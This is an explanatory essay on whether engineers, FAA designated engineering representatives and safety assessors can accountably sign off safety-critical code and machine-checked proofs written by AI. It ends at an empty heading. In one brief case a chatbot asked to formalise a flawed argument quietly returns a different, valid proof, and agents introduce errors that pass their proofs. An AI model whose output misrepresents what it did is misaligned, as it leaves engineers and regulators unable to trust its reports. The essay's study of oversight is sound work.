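# Accountable human sign-off when no human wrote the code or proof

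## What a signature on safety-critical software certifies

A sign-off is a named person's signed statement about a piece of work. Other people rely on the statement, and the signer answers for it. Engineers sign off bridges, boilers, aircraft parts and safety-critical software. Software is safety-critical if its failure could injure or kill someone, as with the program that shuts down a turbine when it spins too fast. The passengers, plant operators and regulators who depend on such software seldom have the time or training to examine it themselves, so they rely on a signer who has both and whom they can question later.

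Sign-off developed when people wrote the code, and a signer who doubted a line could ask the programmer why it was there. In 2026, AI systems write a large share of some companies' software, and some also write the mathematical proof that a program is correct. An engineer can now receive a program and a proof with no programmer to ask. Whether she can sign for them depends first on what her signature certifies, which differs between professions.

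### What the signer states

A licensed engineer has permission from a state or province to practise engineering for the public, and she signs and seals the designs she issues. By sealing a design, she claims it as her own. She need not have drawn every detail, but she must have had responsible charge of the work, meaning direct control and personal supervision. She is therefore vouching for how the design was produced as well as for its quality. An engineer who first sees a design after it is finished has not met this requirement, even if the design is flawless.

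In US aircraft certification, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes certain private engineers, called designated engineering representatives (DERs), to find that technical data comply with airworthiness rules. A DER records this finding on FAA Form 8110-3. The DER vouches that the listed documents comply with the listed regulations, but does not claim to have written them. A colleague or another company may have produced the data.

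An independent safety assessor (ISA) is a person or body outside the development team that gives a signed opinion on the safety argument. This argument is the developers' reasoned case, with evidence, that their system is safe enough for its intended use. The assessor's signature certifies that, in their independent opinion, the argument holds. Close involvement in the work would disqualify an assessor, although it entitles a licensed engineer to seal a design.

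If a program's author is whoever made the choices in it, an AI author poses the most obvious problem for the licensed engineer, who has to ask whether a design can be hers when neither she nor anyone she supervised made those choices. The DER and the assessor never claimed to have made them, but both could rely on someone who had. *Generative AI and the Transformation of Software Development Practices* (Acharya, 2025) describes trust in conventional development as resting on code review, testing and the understanding that a known developer wrote the code and stands behind it. Without that developer, the DER and the assessor still have the documents but not the person who could explain them.

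### Answerability, blame and liability

People use "accountable" to mean several things. Answerability means having to explain a decision, blame here means deserving censure for it, and liability means having to pay or suffer a penalty for its results.

A person may have to explain a harm, or pay for it, without being to blame for it. Suppose a man latches his garden gate with his dog inside. A courier opens the gate and forgets to close it, and the dog gets out and bites a neighbour. The owner has to explain where the dog was, how the gate closes and whether the dog had bitten anyone before. He took reasonable care, so he does not deserve blame. In many US states he will still have to pay the doctor's bill, because the law there makes owners liable for bites whether or not they were careless. The courier is to blame, but if nobody identifies him, he will neither explain nor pay.

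A signature is enough to establish answerability, since it names the person who has to explain. Statutes, contracts and insurance policies can also attach liability to it. But blame depends on what the signer knew, should have known and could have done, so it is harder to assign than liability when nobody understands the work.

Some organizations already accept responsibility for work while disclaiming authorship of it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents ten results whose arguments an internal AI model generated. The company wrote that claiming human authorship would misrepresent both the system's contribution and the nature of human intellectual work. It also wrote of the proofs that "we take responsibility for their correctness". This is a coherent promise to answer questions and correct mistakes. But it is a company's promise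 about theorems, where an error leads to some embarrassment and a withdrawn paper, whereas a licensed engineer or a DER signs in her own name for equipment that can kill people.

### Specification, code, proof and checker

An invented case, the overspeed example, shows what such a signer might receive. A manufacturer needs software that shuts down a rotating machine, or cuts a train's traction power, when speed exceeds a limit. Engineers approve a 200-line specification. An AI system writes 12,000 lines of code and a 60,000-line proof that the code meets the specification, and a proof checker accepts the proof. One employee, the prompter, gives the AI system its instructions but makes none of the choices in the code or the proof.

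The specification states precisely what the software must do. One clause might require that whenever the measured speed has stayed above 3,300 revolutions per minute for 50 milliseconds, the shutdown signal switches on within another 20 milliseconds and stays on until an operator resets it. The code is the instructions that the controller executes. The proof is a chain of logical steps that starts from the meaning of those instructions and concludes that every possible run of the code satisfies the specification, including runs on the many inputs that testers cannot try. The proof checker is a separate program that rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules of logic.

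The part of a proof checker that must be correct can be small enough for several teams to write their own versions. The project that develops Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, lists independent versions of Lean's checking core in C++, Rust and Lean itself (Lean, 2026), so a sceptic can check the same proof with several of them.

Because a checker applies the same rules to every proof, the reliability of a proof's author matters much less. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) relied on this in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, when they used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system that students modify in lab exercises. They did not need to inspect the proofs, because the checker validated them. But they laid out the overall plan in detail, were heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications, and wrote prompts totaling about three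 times the length of their paper's text. They warn that the whole result depends on the top-level theorem being meaningful.

That warning applies to every verified program. A proof shows that the code satisfies its specification, but it is no evidence that the specification is right. Suppose someone typed 3,600 revolutions per minute in the overspeed specification when the machine's limit is 3,300. The AI system writes code that does not act until 3,600, and the checker accepts the proof. The rotor then breaks up at 3,500, even though every step of the proof is valid.

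Omissions are harder to spot than wrong numbers. Lean describes how a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a compression library written in C, into Lean code that passed the test suite, and then proved a theorem about it. In ordinary notation the theorem is

decompress(compress(*d*)) = *d*, for all data *d* no larger than the maximum output size.

This is a strong guarantee that no data go missing. It would also hold for a pair of functions that left the data unchanged, because the equation doesn't require the compressed version to be smaller. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out a related limit in their theorem, which restricts what the system may output without requiring it to output anything. They ran the system to confirm that it does produce output. In the overspeed example the same gap could be lethal, because the statement "The software never shuts the machine down unless the speed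 exceeds the limit" is also true of software that never shuts the machine down.

Such errors have occurred in practice. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) supervised AI agents that wrote security software along with its formal contracts and proofs, and he wrote no code or proofs himself. In a module for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. The prover accepted every obligation it was given, and the opening exchange with another computer succeeded, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation. In a module for the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, the agent fixed a value that was correct for the smallest variant but wrong for the larger ones, and only the published test values for the larger variants exposed the error. Both modules had been proved free of run-time errors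 such as overflow, but neither had been proved to compute the intended function. These cases are therefore a reason to check which properties a proof covers, more than a reason to distrust proof itself.

A fuller specification would have caught both errors, but somebody would then have to judge that specification. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), an account of AI agents that built and verified proof-checking tools, lists the few things a user must still trust and concludes, "The specifications matter most, and no tool can check them". Specifications are part of what engineers call the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a machine-checked proof to mean what it seems to mean.

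### Machine authorship in 2026

The xv6 kernel is 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and the proof about the kernel and the programs running on it is about 1.6 million lines. That is about 240 lines of proof for each line of kernel, compared with five in the overspeed example. The xv6 work took 102 days, including building the framework, and uncovered 11 bugs in a kernel that people had written without verification in mind. Philipp counts about 16 hours of human supervision and 150 euros in AI model fees for three of his modules together. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes one researcher who in five weeks directed AI agents from application code down to the design of a processor sent for manufacture. Hickey writes that "no proof passed through human review" and that the researcher kept human attention for statements, designs and rulings.

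The results of these research projects are self-reported, as is the best-known figure for everyday commercial code. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, its AI model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic says its engineers direct and review that code, and cautions that line counts measure quantity over quality. An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they merge, so AI does part of the reviewing. This doesn't show that anyone is putting AI-written code into train brakes, but it does show that a signer can no longer assume that a human wrote the code.

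Mathematicians have met the same problem on a larger scale. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which cites the repository. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the work to prove correct or fixable, but worried about the majority without Lean verification.

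When a checker accepts a proof, it has verified only the formal text, not the prose beside it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty argument for a true statement about a cubic polynomial and asked it to translate the argument into Lean. The argument factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, so the checker's acceptance of that proof did not support the original argument.

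Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with the Lean version published beside it. In one place the written proof claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, which makes it a weaker result reached by a different route. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. A mathematician can take time to resolve such a mismatch, but it is more awkward for an engineer whose understanding of a 60,000-line proof comes from a ten-page summary, particularly if an AI system wrote the summary.

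In *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver*, Feng, Damevski and colleagues (2026) drew on a panel of software experts to argue that people remain responsible for what AI-written software does, but that accountability becomes harder to locate when people have inspected the software only in part. This is opinion from a single discussion, but it fits the position of anyone asked to sign for the overspeed software. That person can read 200 lines of specification with care, could read 12,000 lines of code if somebody paid for the time, and will almost certainly not read the proof. The licensed engineer, the DER and the assessor would each be signing a different statement about the same package, and each must first decide what they need to know before signing.

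## Licensed engineers and the rule of responsible charge

State law already settles much of what a licensed engineer must know and have done before she signs. Each US state licenses its own engineers through a board that writes rules, investigates complaints and disciplines licensees. The boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which publishes a model law for states to adopt. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) is a membership body with a code of ethics but no power over licences. Its position statement defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision, a definition taken from the model law.

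### From taking on the work to answering for it

Under North Carolina's *Rules of Professional Conduct*, an engineer may take on work only in a technical field where her education or experience qualifies her. If a project goes beyond her field, she can accept the part she is competent in, but other licensed people must do the rest. They can all seal the same drawing if a note states which subject matter each answers for. In the overspeed example, a mechanical engineer who knows turbines but has never written control software could answer for the choice of 3,300 revolutions per minute as the limit, but not for the program that enforces it.

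She must then control the work, with the authority to review, change, reject or approve both the unfinished work and the final product, and she must use that authority "throughout the development of the work". She must know the project's scope, needs, limitations and special requirements. Afterwards she must be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show that she is proficient. She accepts full responsibility, and if anyone challenges her seal, she must use records, calculations and drawings to prove that she had responsible charge. An engineer who kept no record of how she directed an AI system could lose such a case even if she had directed it well.

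Accepting responsibility does not make up for a lack of control. Monica Gilmore, executive director of Mississippi's licensing board, noted in the April issue of NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that engineers will have to account for any work they seal, and asked, "Is that accountability enough?" It is not enough in Wisconsin, where rule text from 2015, published by the state legislature, excludes the "mere assumption" of responsibility for work, without control of it, from supervision and responsible charge. A promise like OpenAI's to take responsibility for its model's proofs would not meet that standard.

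Some older wording fits AI badly. Under the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Signing and sealing of documents*, a seal indicates that the engineer gave "regular and effective supervision" to the individuals whose services affected the quality of the work. She may not seal documents that another person prepared unless she directed and supervised the work. An AI system is not a person, so a lawyer might argue that this prohibition doesn't cover its output. Oddly, a program with no human author would then need less supervision than one with a human author. A board would more likely treat the AI system as a tool and the engineer as the person who prepared the document. She would then have to know it as well as if she had written it.

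A board that finds against an engineer can suspend or revoke her licence or put her on probation. North Carolina training slides, *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), also list restricting her area of practice and requiring her to take more education or retake an examination. Clinton Campbell, a member of Arizona's board, wrote in the same April issue that boards should give immediate attention to failures of supervision and misuse of seals. Disciplinary penalties do not compensate anyone for an injury. The California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge* expressly excludes financial liability from the meaning of "responsible charge", so an injured person there has to seek compensation by another legal route.

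### The Hyatt Regency walkways

A Missouri disciplinary case concerned an engineer who sealed drawings without checking a detail. On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell into a crowded lobby, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. Jack Gillum, the president of the engineering firm, had sealed the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, an engineer at the firm, ran the project under Gillum's supervision. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*, Judge Smith (1988) described how the connections that failed had been built without a proper design.

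In the original drawings, steel rods ran from the roof through both walkways and carried the weight of each separately. The steel fabricator had trouble making this and proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one with a second set of rods. The change doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. A technician at the firm asked Duncan about the change, and Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". The court inferred that he had not done the calculations and tests that would have shown whether the new arrangement was sound.

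Duncan testified that he had intended the fabricator to design the connections. The fabricator had taken the connections on Duncan's drawings to be the finished design. By custom, a structural engineer could leave the design of connections to a fabricator but remained responsible for whether they were adequate.

A state commission found Gillum grossly negligent because he had sealed a drawing without reviewing it or making sure someone else had. It also held that by affixing his seal he had assumed responsibility for Duncan's acts and omissions. The board revoked both men's certificates and the firm's, and the court upheld its decision. STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* quotes the court on Gillum's duty to assure structural soundness "prior to impressing thereupon his seal".

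An engineer who seals AI-written software therefore could not defend herself by showing that she had delegated the coding. It is less certain how far the precedent applies to the proof, because Duncan omitted calculations that a competent structural engineer could have made, whereas no engineer could reasonably read and follow a 60,000-line proof before signing.

The misunderstanding about who had designed the connections carries over more directly. Suppose the overspeed proof assumes that the measured speed is the true speed. The engineer believes that the software detects a broken sensor, but the proof covers only machines whose sensors work. Then nobody has dealt with sensor failure, even though the specification looks complete and the checker has accepted the proof.

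### North Carolina's guidelines on AI

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors has issued unusually concrete guidance on how responsible charge applies to AI. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, approved on 16 July 2025, require a licensee who uses AI to exercise direct control, oversee all the input data and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". She should keep records of the inputs, the outputs, her assessment of the AI tool and how she validated its results. She should use AI only on projects she was already competent to do.

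The requirement to reproduce the output suits calculations. If an AI system calculates the diameter of a drainage pipe, the engineer can repeat the calculation by hand or with ordinary engineering software and should get the same answer. But a software specification has no single right answer. Two good programmers given the overspeed specification would write different code, so an engineer could not literally reproduce the AI system's 12,000 lines and could only write another program that did the same job.

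The board may mean exactly that. If so, she would need to be able to write, without AI, a program and a proof that met the same specification. She might manage the program, but at an assumed 100 lines a day, the 60,000 lines of proof would take her 600 working days. Few engineers could honestly claim to be able to do both, and a manufacturer that had to employ one who could would have little reason to use AI for the proof.

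An engineer could read this more generously, so that the output that matters would be the checker's verdict. The proof checker is not an AI program, so she can rerun it herself to see whether the proof still passes. This is a good way to confirm the result, and it takes far less than 600 days. But the board also wants licensees to ensure that they can fully understand an AI tool's results, and an engineer can reproduce the verdict without understanding anything about the program.

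NCEES settled on a weaker requirement the following month. The AI position in its *Manual of Policy and Position Statements* (2025) calls for "independent checks to confirm accuracy and reliability" before an engineer uses AI output. It also says results should be verifiable, with clear documentation of methods, data sources and assumptions. A machine-checked proof fits this description better than most AI output, because anyone with the files can check it again. However, the position does not bind the states, and NCEES leaves their boards to write specific rules.

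### Case 24-02 and the comparison with an intern

The same disagreement over whether checking the product is enough appears in an opinion by NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which applies the society's code of ethics to short case studies and cannot suspend anyone's licence. Its Case 24-02, in NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), concerns an environmental engineer, Engineer A, who had to write a report about a groundwater contaminant and also had to design changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review A's drafts had retired. Engineer A gave the client's information to an AI program, which drafted the report after a few refining prompts. Engineer A also used an AI drafting tool to produce the plans and specifications.

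A checked the report thoroughly, comparing its key facts with journal articles and searching online for text that matched its phrasing. A then made minor wording changes and sealed it. A gave the plans only a cursory review and made some adjustments for the site. The client found the report satisfactory, though oddly uneven in style, but noticed that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

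The Board concluded that A had kept direction and control of the report, because A was competent in the field and had reviewed it carefully. It still called this use of AI partly unethical, because A had uploaded the client's private information without permission and had not documented technical citations. It found that A had failed to maintain responsible charge of the plans. The Board did not object to AI drafting tools in themselves, but held that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work. Its reasoning on disclosure is hard to follow, because it wrote that the AI contribution was large enough to warrant disclosure, then concluded that A had no obligation to disclose it unless the contract required it.

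The decision draws on two older opinions. In Case 90-6 the Board decided that an engineer could ethically seal documents made with a computer-assisted drafting and design system, whether she had prepared them herself or had directed the engineers who did. It wanted assurance that she was trained to use the system and knew its limitations. In Case 98-3 an engineer with no experience designing or building facilities bought design software on a CD-ROM and began offering those services. The Board found this unethical and wrote that technology must never replace engineering judgment. Both opinions are easy to apply to a program that carries out an engineer's decisions, but they help less with one that makes many of the decisions itself, as the AI system does when it writes the overspeed code.

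NSPE's position statement on responsible charge is hard to reconcile with the finding about the report. Under the statement, an engineer in responsible charge takes part "from conception to completion", and reviewing documents after they are prepared, without involvement in their design and development, does not qualify. The Board quoted this passage when it criticized A's handling of the plans. But A produced both documents in much the same way, by giving information to an AI program and reviewing the output. The main difference was how thoroughly A reviewed them. If that difference decided the case, a sufficiently thorough review can amount to responsible charge, and the position statement is too strict.

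These positions could be reconciled if the report contained fewer engineering decisions than the plans. The AI program had to explain what a contaminant is and how people use it, and A could check each statement against a journal. Plans consist almost entirely of engineering decisions, so an engineer might have to take part in developing them. The Board did not draw this distinction, though it would be a sensible one. It faulted A for relying on the tool "without a comprehensive verification process", which suggests that a comprehensive one might have been enough. The overspeed code resembles the plans because it includes choices about how to smooth a noisy speed reading and what to do after a restart, and people could die if those choices are wrong.

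The Board also compared using AI with directing an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations and understand the results before accepting them. This is good advice about how the engineer should behave, but the comparison is a weaker reason to expect her supervision to work. An intern might spend many months on a 12,000-line program, and the engineer would see the design change and learn what kinds of mistakes the intern makes. She could ask why a strange line was there, and the intern could usually remember.

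An AI system can produce the program too quickly for any of this to happen. It will give a reason for the strange line if she asks, but she cannot assume that the reason describes how the line came about. In the test by Bastounis and colleagues, the chatbot's valid proof did not follow the argument they had supplied. But the comparison with an intern is unfair to AI in one way, because interns do not normally deliver machine-checked proofs with their programs. An engineer may have better evidence that the AI system's code meets its specification than she has ever had for an intern's.

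In the June 2026 issue of NCEES's *Licensure Exchange*, Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, advises engineers to "supervise your intern, monitor your AI". She recommends that firms learn to use AI on administrative tasks such as scheduling before they use it on anything they seal. However, monitoring usually means watching for signs of trouble, and an engineer who only watched would not have the direct control that responsible charge requires. NSPE is still developing its own guidance. Its AI Workgroup is gathering views from engineering firms, insurers and lawyers, according to *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026), NSPE's announcement of a webinar on 14 October.

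### Taking over a finished design

States have rules for when one engineer may seal another's design, because engineers retire, fall ill and quarrel with clients. These rules are the closest existing match for the situation of an engineer who receives a complete AI-written program.

California's definition of responsible charge is relatively favorable to the engineer. The California Code of Regulations lets her either make the engineering decisions or review and approve them, as long as she does so before anyone implements them. The relevant decisions are those that could endanger life, health, property or public welfare, including the choice of design standards and of methods for testing the finished work. To judge whether she had charge, the board considers whether she could answer questions from licensed engineers proficient in the same field. She doesn't have to defend each decision as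 she would under hostile questioning, only to show that she made it, or reviewed and approved it, and knew enough to do so.

In the overspeed example, those engineers might ask why the software waits 50 milliseconds before it acts, what happens if the two speed sensors disagree, and why the shutdown signal stays on until an operator resets it. An engineer who had studied only the specification could answer some of these questions. If the specification did not mention disagreeing sensors, she would have to know how the code handles them. California's test therefore gives her a reason to read the code, but it does not require her to have been present when the AI system wrote it.

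California also lets a successor take responsible charge when the original engineer is unavailable to complete a project, or when the project adapts an earlier design to a new site. The successor must exercise the same control and be able to answer the same questions, and the original engineer generally remains responsible for her own work. North Carolina's rule likewise covers an engineer who takes over from an unavailable licensee. In both states, the successor takes over a design that another licensed engineer had charge of. When an AI writes a program, no earlier engineer has accepted responsibility for the design or remains responsible for its first version.

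Missouri's courts have considered how much it matters who drew the plans that an engineer seals. In 2001 an architect, Allen McInnis, drew up plans for a warehouse and office, then refused to seal them until the builder paid an extra $17,000. The builder hired an engineer, Bruce Bird, who added structural and storm-water calculations, revised the roof, moved a doorway and sealed every page. The licensing board suspended Bird for three years because he had not supervised the architect, although nobody claimed that the plans were substandard.

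The Missouri Supreme Court reversed the decision. In *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent, v. Missouri Board of Architects, Professional Engineers*, Judge Wolff (2008) wrote that the licensing statute "only allocates personal responsibility". It did not require an engineer to have done or supervised all the work under his seal, and in particular did not require him to supervise another licensee such as an architect. Wolff thought the supervision requirement might instead be meant for unlicensed staff such as draftsmen, so that every drawing would meet professional standards.

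Although this seems to help an engineer who wants to seal a finished AI-written program after a careful review, the reasoning about draftsmen works against her. Bird could rely on the architect's licence as some assurance that the plans had met professional standards from the start, but an AI system has no licence. If the supervision requirement exists to protect the public from unlicensed drafters, an AI system seems to belong with the draftsmen.

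Missouri has also changed its statute since then. The version of the Missouri Revised Statutes' *Personal seal, how used, effect of* (2019) that took effect on 28 August 2014 requires licensees to prepare every document they seal, or personally supervise its preparation. They are responsible for the contents even if another licensee drafted the document. Bird's lawyers would find it much harder to win under this wording.

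An engineer could also attach a warning to the seal. NCEES recognizes that engineers sometimes have to seal record drawings, which show what a builder is believed to have built, without having supervised the work. It recommends a caveat that lists the sources, states that the drawing is correct to the best of the engineer's knowledge and adds that nobody can guarantee its accuracy. The caveat is honest, but NCEES does not regard such a drawing as engineering work. A plant operator who received overspeed software with that caveat would know that an engineer had looked at it, but not whether it was safe to start the turbine.

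### Two engineers and the overspeed software

The effect of these rules depends heavily on when the engineer becomes involved. Suppose two licensed engineers, both competent in control software, are willing to seal the overspeed package. Both read all 12,000 lines of code and rerun the proof checker, but neither reads the proof. Ellen first sees the package when it is finished, and reads the specification then. Ruth helps to write the specification, decides what the software should do when the sensors disagree, and receives the code one module at a time. She rejects two modules and has the AI system rewrite them.

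| Test | Ellen, who reviews the finished package | Ruth, who directs the work |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina's sealing rule | Fails, because she had no control during development | Probably passes |
| North Carolina's guidelines on AI | Fails, unless the checker's verdict counts as the output | Fails, unless the checker's verdict counts as the output |
| NSPE's position statement | Fails | Probably passes |
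| Case 24-02 | Uncertain: she reviewed thoroughly but set no constraints | Probably passes |
| California's test | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Missouri's current statute | Probably fails | Passes if directing an AI system counts as supervision |

Ruth does better on most of the tests because she made some of the important decisions and could have stopped the others, although the two women have read the same documents and could answer many of the same questions. No one can say more than that she probably qualifies, because the rules require knowledge of "the work" or an understanding of the outputs, and a board could decide that these include the proof. Ruth would argue that the proof is evidence about her design, much like a laboratory's report on a steel sample, and that she needs to know what it establishes rather than how each step goes. California's example questions partly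 support her, since they concern methods of analysis and design criteria.

If Ellen arrives too late to have had charge of the work, she can have it done again, which she could not have done with a building. If the overspeed software were as cheap to produce as Philipp's security modules, she could set the package aside, write her own constraints and direct the AI system through a second version. Her seal would then certify, as North Carolina intends, that she had been involved from the beginning.

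Because AI-written code is so easy to regenerate, the rule is also easy to evade. Ellen could press a button, let the AI system regenerate nearly identical code overnight and claim to have directed its development. Her records would show that she was present throughout, but not that she decided anything. To distinguish this from real direction, a board would have to look for drafts she rejected, constraints she added and questions she pursued. North Carolina's requirement to keep records of inputs and outputs would help if investigators knew enough about software to understand them.

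### Software without a seal

Most of this remains hypothetical, because many states exempt engineers from licensing while they work on their employer's products. A manufacturer that writes overspeed software for its own turbines could probably sell the turbines without a licensed engineer's seal on the software. A seal is more likely to matter when an outside firm designs a control system for a client, particularly a public body whose contract requires a seal.

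The licensing system has also had trouble accommodating newer kinds of engineering. Elizabeth Beckett, the president of NCEES, wrote in the June 2026 issue of *Licensure Exchange* that fields such as cybersecurity do not always fit neatly into traditional frameworks for licensure and exams. She suggested asking where the public is at risk and whether the present system adequately addresses it. Responsible charge imposes no duty on anyone for an exempt manufacturer's software, so whether a named person signs for it depends on the manufacturer, its customers and whichever regulator oversees the machine.

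## Designated engineering representatives in aircraft certification

The FAA regulates aircraft certification in the United States. Its engineers could not examine everything behind a new design, so it relies on designated engineering representatives (DERs). A DER need not have directed the work she approves, so Ellen's late arrival would not stop her from approving the overspeed package as a DER, though it would count against her in North Carolina. But the FAA forbids a DER to sign until she understands the evidence, which here includes a 60,000-line proof.

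### How the authority reaches the signer

The FAA's *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook* (Order 8110.37F, 2017) traces a DER's authority to Congress. Under 49 U.S.C. 44704, the FAA's Administrator can issue type certificates, which approve the designs of aircraft, engines and propellers. Section 44702(d) lets the Administrator delegate the examination, testing and inspection behind a certificate to a qualified private person. 14 CFR part 183 governs how FAA managers choose these people from applicants. Each DER receives a letter stating what she may approve.

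The regulation lists nine technical fields, including structures, engines, and systems and equipment. Software is not among them, so an engineer who approves software holds her appointment in a field such as systems and equipment. She also needs the FAA's consent before using her authority on a certification project. The FAA usually gives consent when it accepts a certification plan that shows which findings she will make.

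The FAA delegates compliance findings to DERs but keeps control of the rules. DERs may not grant exemptions, set special conditions for an unusual design or interpret a regulation. They follow the same procedures as FAA engineers, and they approve data but never the whole design. The manufacturer has to show that its design complies, and the DER decides whether it has.

A consultant DER can work for any client, while a company DER approves data only for her employer and loses the appointment if she leaves. Her position is awkward because she represents the government while the manufacturer pays her salary. The FAA requires the company to let her act independently.

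### Duties before and after signing

A DER must not sign until all the substantiating data (the evidence that a design meets the rules) are "available, understood" and identified on the form. The FAA does not define "understood", but it expects DERs to follow good practice, meaning methods that years of experience have shown to be reliable. Engineers have decades of such experience with stress calculations but very little with AI-written proofs, so a DER would have few precedents for judging how much understanding is enough. If she kept departing from good practice, the FAA could treat this as misconduct and end her appointment.

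A designated engineering representative (DER) may use as many experienced engineers as she needs to evaluate the data. The FAA's *Documenting Compliance Findings*, a guide to the approval form, lets her name them in a note, but they may not sign, and she accepts responsibility for the approval. The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* adopts the principle that people should treat AI as an algorithm or computer and never as a human. Under that principle, a DER could presumably use an AI reviewer as she would any other software, but could not count it among her experienced engineers.

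A DER is not a federal employee, has no federal protection for her decisions and can be sued for negligence under general tort law. The FAA warns DERs from the start that it "cannot shelter or protect DERs from the consequences of their findings", and it advises company DERs to ask about their employer's policy on covering claims. California's definition of responsible charge, by contrast, leaves out financial liability. After an accident, a claimant's lawyer would certainly ask the DER whether she had understood the proof, since her own handbook required it.

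Nobody may pressure a DER to approve data that she finds non-compliant or has not had enough time to review, and she must report anyone who does. This rule could matter more once AI systems write software. If an AI system produces the overspeed software in a weekend and the manufacturer has allowed a week for approval, her review becomes the main cause of delay. Each revision also needs a new finding, because the form identifies documents by revision and date, and the AI system could deliver the next revision before she has finished reading the current one.

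A mistaken approval is hard to withdraw. The FAA has no official procedure for rescinding the approval form, and warns DERs to make sure the review is thorough before they submit it. If a DER discovers an error after the agency has issued a certificate, she must tell the office that manages the certificate, which must then inform the holder. Once a mechanic has made a non-compliant repair, the only formal way to correct it is an airworthiness directive, and only the FAA can decide whether to issue one.

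### What Form 8110-3 lists

The form is a single page, with extra sheets if the list of data is long. It lists the aircraft, the applicant, and each document's number, title, revision and date. The DER states the purpose of the data and lists the exact paragraphs of the regulations that they satisfy. An entry such as "structural regulations" would be too vague, and she may not list a rule that the data do not support. She signs below a statement that the data "have been examined in accordance with established procedures" and comply with the listed requirements. The FAA counts missing dates and revision levels among the common mistakes.

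The form has one box for approving the data and another for recommending that the FAA approve them. The second box is for DERs who are authorized only to recommend approval, such as new DERs with little experience of working with the FAA. They must reach the same determination as if they were approving the data, and a DER with doubts cannot use the box to hedge. A fully authorized DER who is unsure must discuss her concern with the FAA. If the FAA agrees to make the finding itself, she sends it the data with a written explanation and does not use the form.

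The specimen entry for software lists two documents as evidence of development under DO-178B, an industry standard for airborne software. One is a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which sets out how the developers intend to satisfy the FAA, and the other is a plan for tracking versions. The current version of the standard, DO-178C, dates from 2011. The entry also lists sections 1301 and 1309 of the rules for the relevant type of aircraft, to which the FAA's guide adds "for software aspects only". Broadly, these sections require a system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard.

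Neither plan contains any code. According to the specimen, development is not complete until the accomplishment summary, the developers' final account of what they did, is approved. Software is therefore approved in stages, and approval relies heavily on documents about how people developed it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that developers must use these documents to connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and to show, through testing, that it satisfies each one.

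An AI system could write the plans, the code, the table connecting code to requirements and the accomplishment summary in one night, in any order. The order hardly matters for some of these documents. If the table connects the 50-millisecond clause to a particular function, the DER can look at the function to see whether that is right. But a record that two engineers reviewed that function in March could be false, and she could not tell from the code. A DER who approves AI-written software therefore has to work out which records she can check herself and which she would have to take on trust.

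### The overspeed software on the form

Suppose the overspeed software protects a small turbine on an airliner, and Marian is a company DER with authority over such software. The manufacturer wants her to approve the final package. Her form might contain these entries.

| Part of the form | Marian's entry | What she has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Data that describe the design | Specification, revision C; source code, revision F | Whether the specified behaviour is right for this turbine |
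| Data that substantiate it | Proof, revision F; proof checker's report; test reports | What the proof establishes and what it assumes |
| Purpose | Type certification of the airliner; evidence of development under DO-178C | Whether the records describe what really happened |
| Applicable requirements | 14 CFR 25.1301 and 25.1309, software aspects only | Whether the data support both rules |
| Notes | Speed sensors not included; separate approval required | Whether the proof depends on anything outside her approval |

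The last column lists most of the work. Marian has to determine whether the software complies with the airworthiness rules, and she would be responsible for approving the mistyped limit of 3,600 revolutions per minute even if the proof were valid. She has to check the specification against those rules herself, or with help from an engineer who knows the speed at which the rotor breaks.

The note about sensors is ordinary practice, since the FAA's own examples limit approvals to structural aspects or electrical details. The next reader would also learn from it that someone else must deal with a broken sensor.

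The code describes the design, while the proof substantiates it by giving evidence that it works. The FAA's rule about understanding refers to the substantiating data, so it applies most directly to the 60,000 lines of proof that nobody expects to read. Marian therefore cannot use Ruth's argument that the proof is only evidence about the design, because the rule requires her to understand the evidence.

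### How much a complete review covers

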